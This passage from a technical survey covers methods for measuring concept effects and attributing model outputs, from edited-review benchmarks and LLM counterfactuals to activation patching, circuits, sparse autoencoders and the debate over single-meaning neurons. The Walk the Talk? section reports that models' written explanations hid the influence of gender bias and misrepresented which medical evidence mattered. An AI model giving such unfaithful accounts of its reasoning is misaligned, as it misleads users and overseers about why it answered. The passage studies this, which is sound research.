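Goyal and colleagues propose two checks. One treats the class label as the concept, which should have a large effect on any accurate classifier. The other uses a made-up concept assigned at random, which should have no effect. On coloured digits, the label's effect was 0.152 out of a maximum of 0.2, and the random concept's effect was 0.003. An estimate that fails either check is probably badly wrong, but passing both doesn't prove that it is right.

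### Edited restaurant reviews

For text, people can make the change by hand. *CEBaB* started with 2,299 reviews from OpenTable, a restaurant booking site, and paid workers to edit them. Each edit had to change one concept, for example by making the food sound bad or removing any mention of it, and leave everything else as it was. The four concepts were food, service, ambiance and noise, and each could be positive, negative or unknown. In one toy example, the review "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" has four stars, and changing "excellent lobster" to "terrible lobster" lowers it to two.

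The finished collection has 15,089 texts. Five workers labelled the concepts in each text, and five gave it an overall rating from one to five stars. In 99% of cases, most of the labels agreed with the goal of the edit. Workers received $0.25 per edit, so the 12,790 edited texts cost about $3,200, not including labelling.

The true effect of a concept on a model is then the model's output for one version minus its output for the other. For a BERT model trained to predict the ratings, changing the food from bad to good raised the predicted rating by 1.90 stars on average, compared with 1.84 in the workers' own ratings. The same change in service raised BERT's predictions by 1.42 stars but the workers' ratings by only 0.98, so the model gave service more weight than people did.

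With these answers, *CEBaB* compares methods that estimate the effect without seeing the edited text. The baseline is *matching*. To estimate what would happen if the food were bad, it looks for another real review with bad food and the same values for the other three concepts, and takes the difference between the model's outputs for the two reviews. These are the errors for BERT, where lower is better:

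| Method | How it estimates the effect | Overall error | Error in direction | Error in size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | Difference between two random outputs | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Matching | Another review with the desired concept values | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| Conditioning | Average outputs for reviews with each value | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| S-Learner | A simple model that predicts the output from the concept values | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
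| TCAV | Sensitivity along the concept vector | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| ConceptSHAP | Shapley values for concepts | 1.25 | 1.11 | 0.56 |
| INLP | Removing the concept from the hidden representation | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| CausaLM | Retraining the language model to ignore the concept | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.68 |

No method clearly beat matching on all three measures. S-Learner had a lower overall error, and INLP predicted direction about as well as matching but size much worse. TCAV did no better than a random guess on direction. The comparison puts TCAV at a disadvantage because the method doesn't account for which value the concept changes to, and Kim and colleagues did not design it to predict the effect on a single text. Still, its sensitivities are likely to predict the effect of an edit poorly.

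The edits aren't perfect either. For 176 goals, two workers edited the same review independently, and most of the resulting pairs had ratings within one star of each other. Some edits changed more than the goal required. In one pair about ambiance, the negative version is "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" (one star), and the version that should leave the ambiance unknown is "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" (five stars). The edit reversed the whole verdict, so the difference in a model's output for this pair isn't the effect of ambiance.

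### Edits written by language models

Paying people to rewrite every text is impractical for most users. Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, had a language model do it. They prompt the model to change one concept and hold fixed the *confounders*, which are concepts that influence both the changed concept and the outcome. For example, a restaurant's price might influence both the food and the overall rating. The prompt can also allow changes to *mediators*, the concepts through which the changed concept affects the outcome. The prompt depends on a causal graph, which the user must supply. In the earlier CV example, the senior job is a mediator, and the effect is −2 if it is held fixed and −5 if it can change.

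On the restaurant reviews, the language model's edits gave strong estimates. Each edit requires running a large model, so Gat and colleagues also trained a small network to find good matches among existing texts. Using this network is up to 1,000 times faster and did better than the matching baseline. Averaging over several edits or several matches improved every method they tried.

They also prove that methods based on approximate counterfactuals are *order-faithful*, meaning that if such a method ranks one concept above another, the higher-ranked concept has the larger true effect. Methods that use only the observed data can get the order wrong if there is a hidden confounder. But the guarantee applies only if the edited texts lead, on average, to the same predictions as a real intervention would. In a later test, a language model's edits did not meet this condition.

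### Texts with a known causal history

Human edits are guesses about what a reviewer would have written, so Toker and colleagues built their 2026 benchmark from texts generated by a process they controlled. Equations specify how each concept in their causal graph depends on the others. The language model GPT-4o then writes both the original text and the changed version, using the same invented author and outline for both.

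The benchmark has three sets of texts, each with at least eight concepts: interviews with nurses about the risk of violence at work (1,317 pairs), posts describing symptoms (932) and personal statements for job applications (998). The texts average over 300 words, much longer than the restaurant reviews. Toker and colleagues tested methods for explaining five language models. The order score below is the share of comparisons between two concept changes that a method gets right, so random answers would score about 0.5.

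| Method | Error (lower is better) | Order score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Matching, using a network trained on the same task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching on predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching on predicted concept values | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching on general similarity of the texts | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Edits written by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Removing the concept from a hidden layer (symptoms only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

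This reverses the result for restaurant reviews, where edits by language models had beaten matching. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models are good at imitating how people edit short texts, which scores well on the older benchmark. In the new benchmark, a change must have the consequences that the equations specify. In the job applications, for example, gender affects the applicant's quality only through concepts such as education and work experience. A language model that edits the gender in one statement can't determine how much the education should change.

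The new benchmark also gives matching an advantage, because the candidate texts come from the same generator as the correct answers. For an auditor who wants to measure the effect of gender alone, the language model's narrower edit may be better.

Even the best method made mistakes that would matter in an audit. When GPT-4o judged the job applications, the three concepts with the largest effects were work experience, education and race. The best matching method missed race and listed education, work experience and age. The edits by a language model also missed race and gave education, work experience and socioeconomic status.

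Toker and colleagues also used the counterfactual texts to measure the models directly, by adding up the absolute changes in the class probabilities. For the job applications, GPT-4o's sensitivity was 0.42 to race, 0.21 to gender and 0.36 to age, lower than the effects built into the data (0.64, 0.37 and 0.91). They attribute the lower sensitivity to training that reduces the influence of demographic traits. However, GPT-4o was not trained on these data, so there was no reason to expect it to reproduce their effects. In the interviews with nurses, its sensitivity to race was 0.72, the highest of the five models and above the built-in effect of 0.48.

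### Comparing measured effects with a model's own explanation

Language models can also explain their answers in words, and measuring a concept's effect is one way to check those explanations. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 which of two applicants was better qualified as a nurse, a man of 54 or a woman of 26. In 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it chose the other applicant, now the woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations mentioned age, skills and character, but never gender.

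To do this on a larger scale, they have a second language model list the concepts in each question, propose other values and rewrite the question. They then sample the model's answers to both versions and compare the two distributions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if they are the same:

Σ over answers y of P_new(y) × ln(P_new(y) / P_old(y))

For the nurses, this is 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.74), or about 0.42. The divergence is never negative, so it measures how much the answers changed but not which applicant benefited.

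Small samples give noisy estimates, and large ones take a lot of computation because each answer requires a new run. Matton and colleagues therefore fit one statistical model to all the questions, assuming that similar concepts have effects of similar size. They also assume that each concept can change without affecting the others, so the effects they estimate correspond to the −2 in the CV example.

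"Walk the Talk? Measuring the Faithfulness of Large Language Model Explanations" tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on social bias and medical questions. In some cases the models' explanations hid the influence of social bias or made misleading claims about which medical evidence mattered. Newer models have since replaced all three, but the method needs only a model's answers, so people can apply it to current models too.

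### Bad edits and missing concepts

Every method that changes the input depends on how well the change is made. An awkward edit may be unlike anything in the training data, and the model's output may change because of the awkwardness. Goyal and colleagues' check with a meaningless concept suggests a control that could also be used for text. The editor, whether a person or a language model, rewrites the text without changing any concept, so any change in the output comes from the rewriting. Someone should also read a sample of the edits, since a pair like the one about Shorebreak can't be spotted from a number alone.

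None of these methods measures the effect of a concept that nobody has named. *CEBaB* covers only four concepts, so it can't show whether a model also responds to the length of a review or the type of cuisine. The automatic list that Matton and colleagues use helps somewhat. On the questions about social bias, they found that explanations also left out the influence of safety measures, which earlier work on the same questions had not reported. But the second language model lists only what it recognises as a concept in the question, so it would probably miss a habit of punctuation even if the model under test relied on it.

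## Attributing to features inside the network

The methods in the previous section mostly change a named concept in the input. Another approach looks for the concept in the network's internal features. An *internal feature* is a neuron in a hidden layer or a direction in the layer's activations, such as a concept activation vector. After several layers, some features may respond to stripes wherever they appear in a photograph, which no pixel value does. If so, attributing the zebra score to those features might reflect the effect of stripes more closely than any map over the pixels.

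### Replacing an internal value

*Activation patching* measures what an internal feature does by changing it. A program runs the network on two inputs and stores the values inside it. It then runs the first input again, but replaces one internal value with the value from the second input. In an example from Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, the inputs are "The teacher" and "The teachers", and the target score m is log P("are") − log P("is") for the next word. The effect of an internal value a is

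m(first input | do(a = a₂)) − m(first input)

where a₂ is the value of a for the second input. If replacing one neuron's value raises m a lot, that neuron helps the model choose between a singular and a plural verb. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, note an argument for this kind of replacement: the network really does compute a₂ for some input, whereas it might never produce a zero or a noisy value there.

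Each replacement takes another run. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 32,491 connections between its parts, according to Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, and larger models have many more. *Attribution patching* therefore estimates the effect from the gradient at the first input:

effect ≈ (a₂ − a₁) × ∂m/∂a

Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for every internal value at once. As Hanna and colleagues point out, it is essentially gradient times input with a baseline, and it fails in the same way when the score is saturated. Take the saturated function from earlier, f(a) = 1 − ReLU(1 − a), with a equal to 2 for the first input and 0 for the second:

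| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | f(0) − f(2) | −1 |
| Attribution patching | (0 − 2) × 0 | 0 |
| IG between the two values | (0 − 2) × 0.5 | −1 |

As before, the gradient averages 0.5 between the two values, so IG recovers the true change.

The gradient can also overstate an effect. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared the estimates with real patching and found that they were only fairly weakly related (R² = 0.27) and that the estimates were about twice as large as the real effects. For the connection with the largest estimate, the score rose more and more slowly as the value moved towards its replacement, so the initial slope gave too large an estimate.

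If IG varies only one internal value, completeness guarantees that the value's attribution equals the effect of patching it, apart from the error of approximating the integral with a sum. But one run with the value replaced measures the same effect. IG saves computation only when it uses the same few gradients to compute attributions for many internal features, which requires varying those features together.

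### Conductance

Two of the inventors of IG extended it to hidden layers in 2018. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, keep the straight path from the baseline to the photograph, but use the chain rule to find how much of the change in score passes through each hidden unit. They call this the unit's *conductance*. For a unit with value y, summed over all pixel values, it is

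Cond(y) = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂y × dy/dα dα

The conductances of all the units in one layer add up to F(x) − F(x′), so completeness holds for every layer separately.

*Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje, 2018) proves that conductance equals integrated gradients computed on the hidden layer, along the path the hidden values follow. That path is usually curved. Suppose the input x goes from 0 to 1, two hidden units compute h₁ = x and h₂ = x², and the output is h₁h₂. The conductances are 1/3 and 2/3, whereas a straight line between the same hidden values would give 1/2 each.

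Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on an Inception network with 5,484 filters, each of which detects one pattern anywhere in the image. Some filters with high conductance responded to things people can name, such as glare or red regions. When the researchers switched off the filters with the highest conductance, the network's label changed after 3.7 filters on average, and it took more than 10 for only 3 of 100 photographs.

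However, conductance correlated less strongly with the drop in score from switching off a single filter (0.79) than the filter's activation times its gradient did (0.92). Dhamdhere and colleagues expected this, because switching off one filter at a time resembles taking a gradient. But someone who wants to know the effect of one filter would do better to use activation times gradient, or to switch the filter off.

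### Circuits in language models

In language models, researchers mostly use these estimates to find *circuits*. A circuit is a small part of the network that is enough to produce a certain behaviour, such as making the verb agree with the subject. To test a circuit, Hanna and colleagues run the model on a sentence such as "The keys on the cabinet", but give every connection outside the circuit its value from "The key on the cabinet". If the score is b for the whole model on the first sentence, b′ on the second, and m for the circuit, the circuit's *faithfulness* is

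(m − b′) / (b − b′)

With scores of 0.8, −0.6 and 0.66, it is 0.9.

*Edge attribution patching* (EAP) scores a connection by multiplying the change in the sending unit's output by the gradient at the receiving unit. Hanna and colleagues' variant, EAP-IG, averages this gradient over five blends of the two sentences' embeddings. This reduces the problem of saturation and allows the target score to be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the patched and original outputs. Plain EAP takes the gradient where nothing has been patched. The divergence is at its minimum of zero there, so its gradient is also zero and plain EAP would give every connection a score of zero.

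On six tasks with GPT-2 small, EAP-IG circuits were at least as faithful as EAP circuits. For verb agreement, EAP's circuits failed completely until they contained 1,000 connections. EAP-IG avoided this by giving a high score to one essential connection near the input. Another task uses sentences about two people, such as Mary and John, in which John gives something away and the model has to name Mary as the recipient. On this task, circuits from both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits chosen by real patching soon passed 0.8.

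EAP-IG's scores had a correlation above 0.8 with the real effects on every task, higher than EAP's. But its estimates weren't consistently closer in size to the real effects than EAP's, and both methods' errors were large. EAP-IG is better at finding the few most important connections than at measuring how much each one matters. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding circuits, recommends EAP-IG as the default.

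### Features from sparse autoencoders

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a separate network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a weighted sum of directions from a large set, using only a few directions at a time. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one thing people can name, even if single neurons respond to several things.

Marks and colleagues trained such autoencoders for Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. They then estimated each SAE feature's effect on verb agreement, using IG with ten steps because the plain gradient underestimated effects in the earliest layers. Fewer than 100 features explained most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half. This comparison somewhat favors the SAE features, because the autoencoders failed to reproduce 1–15% of the variance in the activations, and each vector of leftover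 activation was counted as a single item in the circuit. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that such items can't be compared fairly with neurons.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that circuits of neurons can be as small as circuits of SAE features. Their result may differ from that of Marks and colleagues partly because the two groups defined neurons differently. Arora and colleagues used the neurons in the model's multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the blocks that apply a nonlinear function to each unit. Marks and colleagues counted any coordinate of a hidden vector as a neuron, whether or not it came from such a function.

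Marks and colleagues also used SAE features to remove a false cue. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using texts in which gender predicted the profession perfectly. A person then read descriptions of the features in the classifier's circuit and switched off those that seemed irrelevant to the task. On balanced data, the classifier's accuracy in predicting profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, and the share of its predictions that matched gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%. Accuracy in the worst-performing group rose from 24.4% to 76.0%, and to 89.0% after retraining.

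This is more than saliency maps achieved in the studies of unknown cues. The person didn't have to suspect beforehand that the model used gender, but did have to recognise gender when reading the features. Switching features off and measuring the accuracy also tests their effect directly. But Pythia-70M is tiny by current standards, and gender is an easy cue to recognise.

### Scores on recent benchmarks

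Mueller and colleagues built a benchmark to compare methods for finding circuits. For each method, they measure the faithfulness of circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them. They compute the area between the curve of faithfulness against circuit size and perfect faithfulness, so 0 is the best score. In the table, the names task is the one about Mary and John, and the other questions are multiple-choice.

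| Method | Names, GPT-2 small | Names, Qwen-2.5 | Colours, Qwen-2.5 | Colours, Llama-3.1 | Hard science, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Patching every connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.22 |

EAP-IG had the best average across the benchmark, but it usually differed little from EAP and did slightly worse in the last three columns here. On Qwen-2.5, the gradient estimates did far better than the actual patching they approximate. Mueller and colleagues suggest this is because they used too few examples for patching, which is slow. They also point out that patching tests each connection alone, while isolating a circuit requires removing many at once.

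These scores reveal little about small circuits, the ones people can hope to understand, because sizes up to 1% of the connections make up only a hundredth of the range. A method whose circuits failed completely up to 1% and worked perfectly from 2% would still score about 0.015. EAP-IG can therefore score 0.05 or better on three tasks in four families of models in *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026), yet produce poor small circuits in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), which compared it with ACDC, an automated method based on real patching. At ACDC's circuit size, EAP-IG's circuits kept only 2–15% of the accuracy of the four larger models, while ACDC's kept 79–99%. EAP-IG's circuits needed 1.5 to 5 times as many connections to become faithful.

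Mueller and colleagues' other score, the area under the faithfulness curve, has a different weakness. A circuit's faithfulness can exceed 1 if it leaves out parts of the model that work against the right answer. According to *Slaying the Hydra* (2026), a newer method, Matryoshka Attribution, gets most of its lead on this score from faithfulness values above 1.

Different methods also find partly different circuits. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared the 200 highest-scoring connections from two attribution methods in two language models. The methods shared about 118 of each 200, or 42% of all the connections that either method chose. This overlap is far above chance, but the lists still differ noticeably.

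Nobody can say for certain which list is right because, according to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), there is no established way to obtain a provably correct circuit for a real language model. However, Mueller and colleagues trained one model to contain a known circuit and measured how well each method separated its connections from the rest. EAP-IG scored 0.71 and EAP scored 0.73, while guessing would score 0.5. A slower version of EAP-IG that blends the activations instead of the sentences scored 0.81.

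In a second part of the benchmark, on concepts, Mueller and colleagues replace selected features with their values from another question and check whether the answer changes as it should. Averaged over layers, this worked for the position of the correct answer in easy science questions in 54% of cases with SAE features from Gemma-2, 63% with neurons (the ordinary coordinates of the hidden vectors), and 76% with directions fitted using knowledge of the concept. Overall, SAE features were no better than neurons. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a later competition on the same benchmark, reports substantial improvements from nonlinear ways of extracting concepts. It also reports that combining several methods and dropping components with unstable effects helped in finding circuits.

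### Which limits remain

Using a pair of inputs solves the problem of the arbitrary baseline. Someone asking about plurals has "the teachers" in mind as the alternative, whereas someone asking about a zebra's stripes doesn't have a black image in mind. An internal feature with the same value for both inputs correctly gets zero attribution, since swapping one value for the other would change nothing.

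Someone still has to supply the second input, which is easy for short sentences with a fixed pattern but as hard as before for the zebra. With both inputs, one can measure the concept's effect by running the network normally on each and comparing the outputs. Patching only adds information about where in the network that effect arises. Blends of the two inputs along an IG path are also still unlike anything in the training data.

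As with pixels, a feature's share of the score differs from the effect of changing that feature alone. Measuring that effect exactly, by patching the feature, can mislead too. Suppose two internal features each detect stripes and either is enough, so the score is min(1, h₁ + h₂), and both equal 1 for a given photograph. Patching either one to 0 leaves the score unchanged, which suggests that stripes don't matter, but removing the stripes from the photograph sets both features to 0 and lowers the score by 1. Measuring the concept's effect requires finding all the internal features that carry it and replacing them together.

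The impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues also applies to hidden features, because the part of the network above a hidden layer is itself usually a flexible function. The shares assigned to that layer's features therefore don't reveal what a small change in one of them would do.

### Whether a neuron has one meaning

Internal features help with a question about stripes only if one of them represents stripes. For years, most interpretability researchers doubted that individual neurons represent individual concepts. Many neurons in language models respond to several distinct concepts, a property called *polysemanticity*, which *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes as a fundamental difficulty. The usual explanation is *superposition*, the idea that networks represent concepts as overlapping combinations of neurons. Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate these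 combinations.

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, disputed this in his essay "Neural Networks Are Already Clean". His main example is a neuron in an Inception network that responds to both cats and cars. In 2020, he and others had presented it as a textbook case of one neuron responding to unrelated concepts. He now thinks it detects V shapes, such as a cat's pointed face or the front of a car seen at an angle. It also responds to the corner of a pool table, and round shapes inhibit it. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a revision of 30 October clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common.

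Cammarata also examined language models. In 2023, he and his colleagues could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. He now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning, Hindustan Times reports. For Qwen3-32B, a newer model, the essay separates each neuron into "poles", apparently its positive and negative responses. According to passages quoted in thezvi's *I Can See Everything*, about 90% of these poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Thezvi warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. Cammarata calls the audit preliminary, and a technical paper is still to come.

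Neel Nanda leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind and was among the first to propose attribution patching. He found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that he thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. He also worries that people may understand part of what a neuron does but be unable to guarantee that they understand all of it.

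Under the loose definition, patching a neuron that has one meaning can still change how the model handles several things. One neuron in the essay first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself". Cammarata counts these as one meaning with offshoots, because each grew out of the one before. But setting this neuron to zero to test how the model uses the idea of home repairs also changes how it handles the letters "iy". Similarly, switching off the V-shape neuron doesn't isolate the effect of detecting cats, because the neuron also responds to cars and other cat detectors may remain active.

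Even a neuron with a single narrow meaning may be only one of several that carry a concept. Cammarata himself expects a concept like deception to consist of many smaller parts. To test whether his descriptions are good enough to predict effects, researchers can patch the neurons they have matched to a concept and compare the result with the model's response to edited inputs.
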